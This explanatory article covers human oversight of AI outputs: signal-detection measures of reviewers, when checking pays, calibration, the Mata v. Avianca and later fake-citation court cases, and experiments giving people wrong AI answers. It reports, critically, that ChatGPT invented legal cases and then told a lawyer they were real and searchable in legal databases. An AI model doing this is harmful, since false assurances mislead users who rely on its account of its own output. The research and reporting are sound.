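# Human oversight of AI outputs: knowing when a model may be wrong, and how well people catch its errors

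## What a person needs in order to supervise a model that is sometimes wrong

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write fluent answers to almost any question, and some of those answers are false. A traveller who asks for a great coffee shop in Shoshone, Idaho, may get the name of one that does not exist. One person who spoke to National Geographic about planning trips with AI had found more of these inventions in small towns, where the model has no real answer and makes one up. The usual safeguard, which laws and company policies call human oversight, is a person who reads the output and decides whether to use it. People now also rely on this oversight for medical advice, legal drafting and software.

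A hallucination is a false or invented statement that a model presents as fact. Readers can't recognize one from its wording, because the model produces true and false sentences in the same way, by generating words that are likely to follow from the question and the text it trained on. In one of the test items from *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a user wants a cheap French restaurant in Nashville with good food and good service. The right answer is "I recommend Le Sel" and the wrong one is "I recommend Chateau West". To find the mistake, a reader has to look up Chateau West's price tier (3 out of 4) or find a customer's complaint about a "substandard" $80 meal for two. An account of how the assistant reached its answer may not help either. In one version of the item, the researchers added a false claim that the assistant had rechecked the budget evidence and confirmed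 that Chateau West was within budget.

### Four steps, and how each can fail

To catch an error of this sort, the reader has to suspect that something is wrong, have a way to check, interpret the result correctly, and be free to act on it. A failure at any of these four steps lets the error through, so if each step succeeds four times in five, the reader catches only about two errors in five.

When a person fails to suspect an error, usually no one notices. A traveller who sees nothing odd in the café's name does not look it up, and never realises there was a decision to make about whether to check it.

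How a person can check an output depends heavily on the kind of error. A map search settles the question about the café. A legal database shows whether a cited case exists, which is how invented citations in court papers come to light. Omissions are harder to find. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), which deals with AI in legal work, argues that nothing in a draft points to the precedent it missed, so the only way to find the gap is to redo the research. That seems too strong for readers who have relevant knowledge of their own. In an experiment summarised in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught planted omissions about as often as planted factual errors, though they caught only a quarter to a third of each.

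A lack of knowledge makes it harder to judge whether an output is right. A non-expert here is someone who could not reliably answer the question without help, and an expert in one field is a non-expert in another. In *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), 12 people with teaching experience rated educational videos. One video, on the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, wrongly placed the copying of DNA in the first stage of division instead of before it. All 12 had the video in front of them and good reason to look closely, but they accepted the explanation as essentially correct. One of them remarked that they lacked the background to judge it.

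Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that supervision of an AI system reduces risk when the supervisor has the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge of the situation, self-control, and suitable intentions. They warn about "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or objections that the workplace ignores by default. Self-control can fail when the job is so dull that an ordinary person's mind wanders. The European Union's data protection supervisor, EDPS (2025), likewise cautions that simply adding a human to a decision process does not ensure better outcomes.

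### The problem before chatbots

Engineers and psychologists encountered most of these problems decades ago in control rooms and cockpits. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, observed that designers automate a process because they think the operator is unreliable, then leave the same operator to monitor the machine and take over when it fails. Even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Skills also fade without practice, so the operator who takes over in an emergency is out of practice. And if the computer makes the decisions because human judgement was not good enough, the person monitoring it has no sound basis for deciding which ones to accept. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". A review some thirty years later, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, found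 that the ironies remained even though the technology had become faster and more reliable.

Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over contrary evidence. The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka introduced the idea in the 1990s, in research largely on aviation. In the classic definition, which Sterz and colleagues quote, people use the machine's output as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The bias takes two forms. In an error of omission, the person misses a problem because they relied on the machine to flag it and it did not. In an error of commission, the person follows a wrong instruction despite information that contradicts it. In one cockpit experiment, every pilot who received a false automated alert to shut off an engine did so, although the same pilots insisted in interviews that they would not.

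### Counting what a reviewer catches

Grading a reviewer requires two measures. The catch rate is the share of wrong AI answers that the reviewer rejects or corrects, and the false-alarm rate is the share of right answers that the reviewer rejects. The catch rate means very little on its own, since a reviewer who rejects everything has a catch rate of 100%.

Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology concerned with decisions on uncertain evidence, combines the two. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, applied it to the supervision of AI, and *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies it to tests of how well people check AI-assisted work. Suppose that each answer strikes the reviewer as more or less suspicious. Right answers produce a bell curve of suspicion, wrong answers produce a second bell curve somewhat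 higher up, and the reviewer rejects whatever falls above some threshold. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two peaks in standard deviations:

$$d' = z(\text{catch rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate})$$

Here z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(10%) is −1.28. A d′ of zero means the reviewer does no better than chance. For example, a reviewer who decides by coin toss whether to reject each answer has a catch rate of 50%, a false-alarm rate of 50% and a d′ of zero.

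If a reviewer checks 1,000 answers, 50 of them wrong, and rejects half of the wrong ones and 10% of the right ones, the reviewer's d′ is 0 − (−1.28) = 1.28. The reviewer removes 25 wrong answers and 95 right ones. That leaves 880 accepted answers, 25 of them wrong, so the error rate falls from 5% to 2.8%. Roughly four in five of the 120 rejected answers were right.

These figures are not too pessimistic. Dong and colleagues also showed their 12 raters an AI system's scores for the videos, after secretly replacing some with wrong ones. The raters disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct scores, giving a d′ of about 1.13. They knew that the system could be wrong, but not that anyone had altered its scores.

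Judged by accuracy alone, the reviewer in the example does worse than someone who accepts all 1,000 answers unread. Accepting everything is the right decision 95% of the time, while the reviewer decides correctly only 88% of the time (855 right answers accepted and 25 wrong ones rejected). The entry on signal detection in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science explains that accuracy mixes up how well a person can tell two cases apart with how cautious that person chooses to be. In the table, d′ stays at 1.28 and only the threshold changes.

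| Threshold | Errors caught, of 50 | Right answers lost, of 950 | Errors among accepted answers | Suits a case where a missed error costs about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 10 | 16 | 4.1% | 3 times a lost right answer |
| As in the example | 25 | 95 | 2.8% | 8 times |
| Strict | 40 | 313 | 1.5% | 25 times |

*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* gives the formula behind the last column. A reviewer should reject an answer only when the impression it makes is sufficiently more likely to come from a wrong answer than from a right one. The required ratio is the odds that an answer is right, here 950 to 50 or 19, multiplied by the stakes of a right answer relative to those of a wrong one. If the two kinds of mistake matter equally, the reviewer needs evidence that is 19 times as likely to come from a wrong answer as from a right one. When errors are rare, a reviewer who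 accepts most answers may therefore be following the odds, but will still miss most of the errors.

Chen and colleagues show that a reviewer's threshold for rejecting recommendations can change greatly while its catch rate barely moves. Their reviewers were AI models, not people, and were always shown the evidence that exposed each error. As the assistant's account of its own checking grew longer, the catch rate across the five models stayed at 99% or above. But the most susceptible model went from rejecting 58% of correct recommendations to rejecting 96%, which someone who looked only at caught errors would have missed.

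### When a check is worth making

Checking takes time, and false alarms waste good work. A check therefore pays when

$$P(\text{wrong}) \times \text{catch rate} \times \text{loss avoided} > \text{cost of checking} + \text{expected cost of false alarms}$$

where the last term is P(right) × false-alarm rate × the cost of one false alarm. Say that a check takes the reviewer in the example 2 minutes and that each right answer rejected wastes 10. The right-hand side comes to 2 + 0.95 × 0.10 × 10 = 2.95 minutes. The left-hand side is 0.05 × 0.5, or 0.025, times the loss. So the check pays if catching an error saves more than 118 minutes, about two hours. Let the model improve until only 1% of its answers are wrong, and the figure rises to about ten hours.

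People seem to respond to this balance, at least roughly. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports five studies in which 731 participants solved mazes with a simulated AI. The studies measured overreliance, which means accepting an AI answer that is wrong. Explanations from the AI made no difference to overreliance on easy mazes but reduced it on hard ones, where following the explanation was much less work than solving the maze alone. Overreliance fell further when the explanation was easier to follow, and it also fell when a correct answer earned more money. Mazes are very different from medical or legal questions, but the result counts against the view that people accept machine errors purely out of habit.

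*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) formalizes the rule. Its model omits false alarms but requires a worker who detects an error to redo the task. Catching an error is therefore worth less when the worker is a non-expert, who is less likely to redo the task correctly. A worker who does all the work of checking but bears only part of the loss from an error will rationally skip checks the employer would want, even without bias or laziness. So whether a worker has what Sterz and colleagues call "fitting intentions" depends partly on how the work and losses are divided.

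To work out how long a person should check a draft, *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) treats checking as a search. If an error is present, the chance of finding it within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average number of minutes it takes to find one. Each further minute yields less than the one before, so the reader should stop when one more minute of checking is expected to save only a minute. This happens when the share of drafts still hiding an error has dropped to κ/(c − R), where c is the number of minutes lost later if an error escapes and R is the number needed to repair it now. With κ = 5, R = 10 and c = 600, the stopping point is about 0.85%, so a model that errs less often than that is not worth checking, while one that errs in 5% of drafts should be checked for about nine minutes per draft.

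As long as the model's error rate stays above the stopping point, improving the model makes the work faster but doesn't reduce the rate at which errors get through, which stays at 0.85% because a sensible reader checks less. This assumes the reader knows the model's error rate. If the model errs in more than 8.5% of drafts and the reader believes it is ten times more reliable than it is, the reader spends about 12 fewer minutes checking each draft, but the total time per draft rises by about 33 minutes once someone has dealt with the errors that escaped. Being ten times too suspicious adds only about 7 minutes to the total.

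Lijo tested how misplaced trust affects an AI reviewer checking figures in short business briefs. When the reviewer was told that the drafting model erred a tenth as often as it really did, it checked 7 fewer of the 9 figures than when it was told the true rate, and the share of briefs in which it passed a wrong figure rose from zero to 22.5%. This supports the idea that misplaced trust reduces checking and lets errors through, but because the reviewer was an AI, it is not evidence about how strongly people would react.

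### Knowing which answers are doubtful

A person who knows only a model's overall error rate can judge how much to check but not which answers to check. To choose among answers, they need a signal attached to each one, such as the model's stated confidence. The quality of that signal depends on two separate properties, calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches actual accuracy. If a model is perfectly calibrated, 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence are right. Discrimination is the degree to which confidence is higher on right answers than on wrong ones.

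Suppose a model attaches 95% confidence to each of 1,000 answers, and 950 of them are right. It is perfectly calibrated, but a person can't use its confidence to choose which answers to check. A second model also gets 950 right, but it attaches 80% confidence to 200 of its answers, of which 160 are right, and 98.75% to the other 800, of which 790 are right. It is perfectly calibrated too, and a person can use its confidence to decide what to check first, because the 200 less confident answers contain 40 of the 50 errors. A common measure of this difference, called discrimination, is the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. The first model scores 0.5, the same as a coin toss, and the second scores about 0.82.

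If the reviewer from the example checks only the flagged fifth of answers, with the same 50% catch rate, they catch 20 errors instead of 25 and discard only 16 right answers instead of 95. Each error caught takes 10 checks instead of 40. At the same 2 minutes per check and 10 minutes per right answer discarded, a flagged answer is worth checking if catching an error saves more than 28 minutes. An unflagged answer is worth checking only if catching an error saves more than about eight hours. In a great deal of ordinary work, the saving falls between those two figures, so only the flagged answers are worth checking.

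The reviewer could also spend the saved time on the flagged answers, giving each one five times as long. Under Lijo's search formula, this would raise a 50% catch rate to about 97%, and the reviewer would find 39 of the 50 errors in the same total time as before. The extra time helps only if the reviewer was missing errors for lack of time. A rater who did not know when DNA is copied would have gained little from spending five times as long on the cell division video, unless they used the time to look it up.

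In either case, the reader misses the ten errors outside the flagged fifth of outputs. The model's confidence in them is almost 99%, and a reader who has learned to trust the signal has less reason than before to suspect them.

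## Lawyers who filed court papers citing cases that do not exist

A person who can't tell which of a model's answers are doubtful can still check all of them if each check takes little effort. Legal citations are easy to check, since anyone can type one into a free website to see whether the case exists. Lawyers also have good reason to check, because they sign what they file and judges can fine them for false statements. Even so, courts have now dealt with more than two thousand cases in which someone relied on material that an AI tool had made up.

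### Mata v. Avianca

In February 2022 Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, claiming that a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight from El Salvador to New York. Avianca asked the federal court to dismiss the claim because Mata had missed the two-year deadline in the Montreal Convention, the treaty that governs such injuries. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted to argue that a bankruptcy had paused the two-year period. He had practised for about thirty years, always in state courts, and his firm's research service gave him only limited access to federal cases.

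Judge P. Kevin Castel's June 2023 sanctions opinion in *Mata v. Avianca* describes what Schwartz did next. He had heard about ChatGPT from the press and his family, had never used it, and assumed it was "like a super search engine". He first told it to argue that bankruptcy suspends the deadline. ChatGPT made some general remarks and then agreed, without citing any cases. He then asked for supporting case law, specific holdings and more cases. Each request implied that such cases existed, and ChatGPT produced them. Six of the decisions cited in his brief were made up.

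Schwartz never had the full text of any of the invented cases, only excerpts that ChatGPT had written. He used his firm's research service to confirm two of the cases ChatGPT gave him. He also looked up one of the invented ones, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, and could not find it. His testimony left unclear whether he did this before he wrote the brief or some weeks later. He told the court he had supposed the case was unpublished or under appeal and "just never thought it could be made up."

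Peter LoDuca, a colleague of more than 25 years, signed the brief because Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that federal court. LoDuca read it for flow and grammar but did not look up any of the cases it cited, and he filed it on 1 March 2023.

Two weeks later the opposing lawyers, who represented Avianca, told the court that they could not find most of the cases, and they listed seven. Judge Castel could not find them either, and in April he ordered LoDuca to produce copies. LoDuca and Schwartz responded with more text from ChatGPT. In that text, *Varghese* starts as a claim over one man's death and turns into another man's complaint that an airline refused to board him because the flight was overbooked. Castel called its legal analysis "gibberish". Schwartz did not admit where the cases had come from until 25 May, after Castel had threatened sanctions. Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty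 on the two lawyers and their firm, and wrote that the record "would look quite different" if they had owned up in March or April.

### Asking the model whether the case is real

Schwartz also gave the court screenshots in which he had asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was a real case and whether the others were fake. ChatGPT answered that they were real and that he could find them on Westlaw and LexisNexis, the main commercial legal databases. In his first sworn statement, he presented these answers as assurances that had misled him. Twelve days later he swore that he had asked only after the judge's order of 4 May, when he already suspected the truth, and that the answers had confirmed his suspicion. Castel treated the conflict between the two accounts as evidence of bad faith.

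On either account, ChatGPT's answer was no evidence that the cases existed, because it had not looked anything up. It generated a likely reply from the same training that had produced the citation, so whatever made the citation look plausible also made "yes" a plausible reply.

A check is informative only if it gives different results for real and invented cases. Suppose half of a chatbot's citations are invented, and when asked whether each case is real, it answers "yes" for 95% of the real ones and 90% of the invented ones. A "yes" then raises the chance that a case is real from 50% to only 51%. If a database search finds 98% of real cases and wrongly appears to find 1% of invented ones, a match raises that chance to 99%. Many chatbots can now run such a search themselves, but the lawyer still has to open the document they retrieve, because that document is the evidence.

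The law firm Pinsent Masons drew criticism for references that an AI tool had invented. According to Chambers, it then drew more criticism for its letter explaining them, which it had also written with AI and which was still wrong.

### What the record counts

In April 2025, Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, began collecting decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material. By 23 November 2026 he had found 2,334, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). His database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, also includes a few decisions where the use of AI remained unconfirmed. It counts only errors that somebody caught and a court wrote about. Nobody knows how many others went unnoticed, or how many filings involved AI.

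Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, analysed the database on 12 October 2026, when it held 2,184 cases. Of the 1,492 American cases, 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. The cases involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

The number of new cases worldwide each quarter has started to fall. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to late November. Charlotin largely credits better AI models. Another possibility is that errors have become harder to catch. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, said in February that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or false statements of law (Calvert, 2026, *A Ceaseless Struggle*).

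Those errors are harder to check. Anyone can discover that a case does not exist, or expose a false quotation by searching the real case for the words. But if a brief cites a real case for a point it does not support, the reader has to understand both the decision and the argument to notice. Advocate Magazine's *How AI introduces errors into your documents* points out that such a citation passes the standard database check, and that a quick skim may even confirm that the case deals with a related area of law. The brief in *Mata* contained this error too. Only one of its real cases supported the point for which the lawyers cited it, and a second did so in part. If Schwartz had looked up every citation and deleted the invented cases, he would still have had almost no authority for his argument.

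### Two decisions of 2026

In January 2026, the plaintiffs in a Delaware dispute over legal fees filed a brief that their lawyers had revised with an AI tool. Five days later, the other side told the court that the brief contained fictitious citations, fabricated quotations and invented legal propositions. The plaintiffs' lawyers filed a corrected version the next day, but the judge found that they had removed the quotation marks and kept the false descriptions of the law (Will, 2026, *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*). The corrected brief still cited a real decision for a principle about the financial interests of company fiduciaries, but that decision concerns the use of company money for personal benefit and does not contain the principle.

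Removing the quotation marks made the error harder to find. Before that, anyone could have searched the decision for the quoted words. Now the sentence read as a lawyer's summary, and only someone who could understand the decision would know it was wrong. An Oregon court had already called a similar edit a cover-up in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, where lawyers deleted the fake cases but left the statements of law that rested on them.

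Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* reports that the partner who signed the Delaware brief chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and was leading a pilot of the tool he had used. He had assigned the citation check to a junior lawyer and a paralegal, and filed the brief without checking the citations himself. The firm's policy required an experienced lawyer to review AI output, and more than 200 employees had completed its training on AI ethics. Because of these safeguards, Will spared the firm and ordered the partner to pay $2,500 himself. She did not order him to take a course on AI because he had already taken several and helped run the firm's own.

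In June the Ninth Circuit, another federal appeals court, fined the lawyers in *Lnu v. Blanche* $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. The lawyers had filed a motion to correct their errors. According to Vaquill, the court wrote that it might have been more lenient if they had used that motion to disclose their use of AI and apologise. The Fifth Circuit made a similar remark in *Fletcher v. Experian*, where it fined a lawyer $2,500.

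Judges weigh what lawyers do after someone spots the error, so the size of a sanction is a poor guide to how serious the error was. Many lawyers receive only a warning. Of the 587 American entries involving lawyers, Vaquill found a professional sanction in 116 and a sum of money in 158. The median sum was $3,000, and the largest was $110,204, in *Couvrette*. A Colorado lawyer who blamed an intern for the fake cases was suspended for a year and a day and served 90 days of it. In New York, a federal judge ended a case over false citations and then ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered them, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*.

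### Why nobody looked

Ignorance explains the lawyers' conduct in *Mata*, at least until Avianca objected. Pfefferkorn, in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, examined 114 American cases involving lawyers, dating from June 2023 to October 2025. In many of them, the lawyer had not understood that AI tools can produce false results. But the largest increases in such filings came after *Mata* had made the danger widely known. Part of that growth must reflect wider use of AI. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates at law firms used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier.

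Ignorance can't explain why some lawyers cite fake cases again after a warning. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* reports that the Alabama Supreme Court sanctioned a lawyer who promised to stop and then cited "nonexistent cases at the end of the very next sentence". The New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage* describes an appeal in which a lawyer acknowledged "a serious error" in a reply brief that added more fictitious cases. The papers in that appeal ended up with 23 fake citations. These lawyers knew that AI tools invent cases but apparently did not suspect the particular cases in front of them, as automation bias would predict.

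Time pressure is harder to assess. Pfefferkorn found that half of the firms involved were solo practices and another 40% had no more than 25 lawyers, and she points to their heavy caseloads and lack of support staff. But small firms make up much of the American legal profession, and without knowing what share of all filings they produce, we can't tell whether they make this error more often than large firms do. A rushed deadline can explain an unchecked brief, but not in *Mata*, where Schwartz obtained a month's extension before the first filing and then had almost six weeks between Avianca's objection and the second.

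Delegation fits the detailed cases better. LoDuca trusted Schwartz, who trusted ChatGPT, and the Delaware partner trusted a junior lawyer and a paralegal. Two people who each catch four errors in five, working independently, would together miss only one in 25. If the second reads only for grammar, as LoDuca did, the pair miss one in five. If the first also checks less carefully because a senior colleague will sign the document, the pair miss more errors than the first would have missed working alone. Courts make only a small allowance for this. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that in a federal case in Delaware, two lawyers were fined $3,000 and a local colleague who had received the brief at the last minute was not penalized, but the judge still found that he had broken the rules of professional conduct.

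Some lawyers trusted AI tools made for their profession, which retrieve documents from a legal database before writing an answer. This should reduce hallucinations, but UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues in which such tools still hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time. At the lower rate, a lawyer who asked ten unrelated questions would have about a one in six chance of getting ten answers without a hallucination. The study also tested GPT-4, which is now several generations old, so current products may do considerably better.

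In *United States v. Farris*, which the Sixth Circuit decided in April 2026, the lawyer had used CoCounsel, made by the company that owns Westlaw. The court warned that the risk remains "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers". Vaquill found a named tool in only 117 of the 587 lawyer entries. About 57 of these mention ChatGPT or a related model, and 30 to 40 mention a product sold to lawyers. So misplaced trust in legal tools explains some of the errors, though probably not most.

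A lawyer may rely on AI without having chosen to use it. In November 2026 it emerged that a senior prosecutor in England had cited a precedent to the High Court that did not exist. According to the Guardian report quoted in *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (2026), the reference apparently came from an AI answer that appeared during an ordinary internet search.

A small minority of careless lawyers could account for these numbers. The United States has more than a million lawyers, so there could be a few hundred cases a year even if nearly all of them checked every citation. Charlotin told Robert that there are not that many cases, "all things considered".

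### What a duty to review can do

The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, updated its supervision guidance on 12 June 2026, according to RPC's *Lawyers Covered* (2026). The update followed a court ruling about legal work by unqualified staff, but it also addressed AI. Under the guidance, *Effective supervision*, firms should consider how to supervise AI-assisted work effectively in practice and ensure that the output receives "appropriate human review, scrutiny and professional judgement". An authorised person must keep ultimate responsibility for the service. The guidance sets no new standards, and its short passage on AI does not specify what a reviewer of AI output has to check.

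The SRA was more specific in August, when its warning notice *Misuse of AI* (2026) told solicitors to make sure that every case they cite is genuine and relevant, has a verifiable citation, and advances the argument. A clerk with a database can verify the citation, but judging whether the case advances the argument requires someone who knows the law.

A duty of this kind makes the solicitor responsible for an error, so they can't blame the software or the trainee. It also gives firms a reason to pay for the time and database access that checking requires. The general part of the supervision guidance helps because, under it, supervisors should consider whether they have the expertise to understand the work, and firms should consider how many people one supervisor can oversee.

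The same guidance lets supervisors check only a small sample of low-risk, standardised work. Sampling can reveal whether a trainee's work is generally sound, but it is a poor way to find one invented case. If one of the 30 citations in a brief is false, a supervisor who checks five has a one in six chance of finding it. Checking all 30, at three minutes each, takes an hour and a half.

A written duty also does not ensure that anyone carries it out. The Delaware firm's policy already required an experienced lawyer to review AI output, but a brief containing false statements still reached the court. The firm avoided a sanction because of the policy.

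Supervision rules for law firms do not apply to people who represent themselves, the larger group in the American record. The federal rule that Castel applied covers them, because they too certify that their legal arguments have a basis in existing law. They can check whether a case exists about as easily as a lawyer can, but judging whether it supports their argument takes legal knowledge that people usually hire a lawyer for.

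## Experiments in which people were given wrong AI answers on purpose

Court records include only the invented cases that somebody caught, so they can't show how often people accept wrong AI answers. Researchers can measure this by giving people wrong answers on purpose. In 2026, one team tested people on logic puzzles with a chatbot that was right about half the time, and another used film trivia and an AI that was nearly always wrong. Both found that people did worse, and felt more confident, when a wrong AI answer was available than when they had no AI.

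### Seven puzzles and an unreliable chatbot

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three studies with 1,372 people in total and predictions registered in advance. Each participant tried seven puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which the first answer that comes to mind is wrong. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people immediately think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

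Some participants had a chatbot based on GPT-4o beside each puzzle. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer on some randomly chosen puzzles and the tempting wrong answer on the others, each time with a short explanation. Participants could consult the chatbot as often as they liked, ignore it or overrule it.

In Study 1, a laboratory experiment with 359 people, those without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with it solved 71.0% when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. These figures include the nearly half of puzzles on which people never opened the chat. When they opened it, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. People with the chatbot rated their confidence at 77.0% on average, 11.7 points higher than people without it. Those who by chance received more wrong answers were not reliably less confident.

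Shaw and Nave call this behaviour "cognitive surrender", which means adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of using one's own intuition or reasoning. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, such as using a calculator for a sum while staying in charge of the problem. Across the three studies, when people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they gave the same wrong answer in 73.2% of cases, which Shaw and Nave counted as surrender. People overruled the chatbot and solved the puzzle in 19.7% of cases, and overruled it but still got the puzzle wrong in the remaining 7.1%.

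That count probably overstates the chatbot's influence, because many people would have made the planted error anyway. Someone who already thinks the ball costs 10 cents, and then reads the same answer in the chat, counts as having surrendered. The Study 1 figures allow a rough estimate of how many errors the chatbot caused. When it gave wrong answers, accuracy fell by 14.3 points, and people consulted it on 52.8% of those puzzles, so every 100 consultations led to about 27 fewer right solutions (assuming that an unopened chat had no effect). People followed the wrong answer in about 53 more of those consultations, but most of them would have been wrong without the chatbot. By the same calculation, 100 consultations of the chatbot when it gave right answers led to about 46 more right solutions.

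The studies also did not observe scrutiny directly, so a person who thought hard and ended up agreeing with the chatbot looks the same in the data as one who copied it. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) finds this gap throughout the research it reviews, with nearly every study recording whether people relied on an answer but few recording whether they doubted it or tried to check it.

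In Study 2, Shaw and Nave gave some of the 485 participants only 30 seconds per puzzle. Without the chatbot, the time limit cut accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%. Under the limit, people who used the chatbot at least twice solved 71.3% of the puzzles when it was right and 12.1% when it was wrong. In both studies, people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers. People who scored higher on a short intelligence test were more likely to resist those answers in Study 1 but not in Study 2.

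### Payment and feedback

In Study 3, 450 people did the puzzles online. About half earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned after every puzzle whether they were right. This group rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the group without payment or feedback.

They also rejected fewer of the right answers, 7.8% compared with 12.4% in the other group, so they had not just become more suspicious of everything. Their d′, which measures how well people tell wrong answers from right ones, was about 1.2 with payment and feedback, compared with 0.3 for the group without. Shaw and Nave do not report d′, so these values were calculated independently from their follow rates. They cover only puzzles on which people opened the chat. Since people chose when to open it, the two groups may have consulted it on different kinds of puzzle.

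The extra effort probably explains much of the improvement. On puzzles without the chatbot, the paid group was right 64.2% of the time and the other group 42.4%. Checking an answer to such a puzzle means solving it, so people who solve more puzzles have more chances to notice that the chatbot is wrong.

In another experiment, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI's advice was right 75% of the time. The published totals imply that people rejected about 39% of the wrong advice, nearly twice the share in Shaw and Nave's unpaid group. But they also rejected about 28% of the right advice, so their d′ was again about 0.3. Comparing catch rates alone would have been misleading, because these participants were more willing to reject advice but no better at telling right advice from wrong.

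Because Shaw and Nave combined payment with feedback, their study can't show how much each contributed. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) varied feedback on its own. In its third experiment, 420 students answered questions on science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI or received a bare hint. The AI was right on the first four questions for some students and wrong on all four for others. On the fifth, the AI always opposed a correct answer that the student had given with high confidence (95% on average).

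| AI's record on the first four questions | Abandoned a correct answer, with feedback | Abandoned a correct answer, without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

Among students who discussed the questions, the AI's record made no reliable difference without feedback. With feedback, students learned to resist an AI that had misled them, but two-thirds of those with a helpful AI let it talk them out of a correct answer. Feedback therefore teaches people how reliable an AI has been so far, which does little to protect them from the occasional error of a good one. Shaw and Nave's chatbot was wrong so often that feedback could quickly show people it was unreliable. If a chatbot were wrong once in twenty answers, the same feedback would mostly confirm that people had been right to follow it.

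No other team seems to have published a direct replication of Shaw and Nave's studies. Jones and colleagues come closest, and they agree that people readily adopt wrong AI answers and that feedback changes this.

### Film questions that the AI got wrong

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments on abstention, the choice to decline a question instead of guessing. The 3,132 participants each answered six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham* and the vehicle Monica drives in the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway*. Such details rarely appear in writing, so a model trained mostly on text tends to invent them. The model in the experiments, Step 3.5 Flash, was nearly always wrong.

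Participants could always say they didn't know. In Study 1a, those in the AI group could ask the live model each question. From Study 1b on, they saw one of three answers the researchers had recorded from the model. In the payment conditions, participants earned 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and neither earned nor lost money for saying they didn't know. Each cell in the table shows the figure without AI, then the figure with AI.

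| Study | Payment | Abstained | Correct | Confidence (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a (314 people) | No | 36% → 6% | – | – |
| 1b (310) | No | 44% → 3% | – | – |
| 2 (812) | No | 17% → 1% | 28% → 10% | 29.6 → 75.9 |
| 2 | Yes | 21% → 2% | 33% → 17% | 37.7 → 73.5 |
| 3 (843) | No | 32% → 2% | 28% → 11% | – |
| 3 | Yes | 41% → 8% | 27% → 16% | – |
| 4 (853), advice shown unasked | No | 35% → 1% | 27% → 7% | – |
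| 4, advice shown unasked | Yes | 39% → 7% | 27% → 14% | – |

Press reports have combined figures from different studies. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* reports that with AI advice, abstention fell from 44% to 3%, accuracy fell from 27% to 9% and confidence rose from 30% to 76%. The abstention figures come from Study 1b, the accuracy figures pool the unpaid groups in Studies 2 to 4, and the confidence figures come from Study 2, where only 17% abstained even without AI. The article also says that payment raised abstention from 3% to 8%, but this compares unpaid people in Study 1b with paid people in Study 3.

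The abstention rate without AI ranged from 17% to 44% on the same six questions, so it depends heavily on the set-up. Marcoccia and colleagues suspect that asking for a confidence rating in Study 2 encouraged people to guess. They also counted blank answers and random typing as abstentions. In a task that paid 30 pence, some of those probably came from people who didn't want to make the effort, and who could simply copy the AI's answer when they had one. But low effort would not explain why confidence more than doubled in the unpaid groups.

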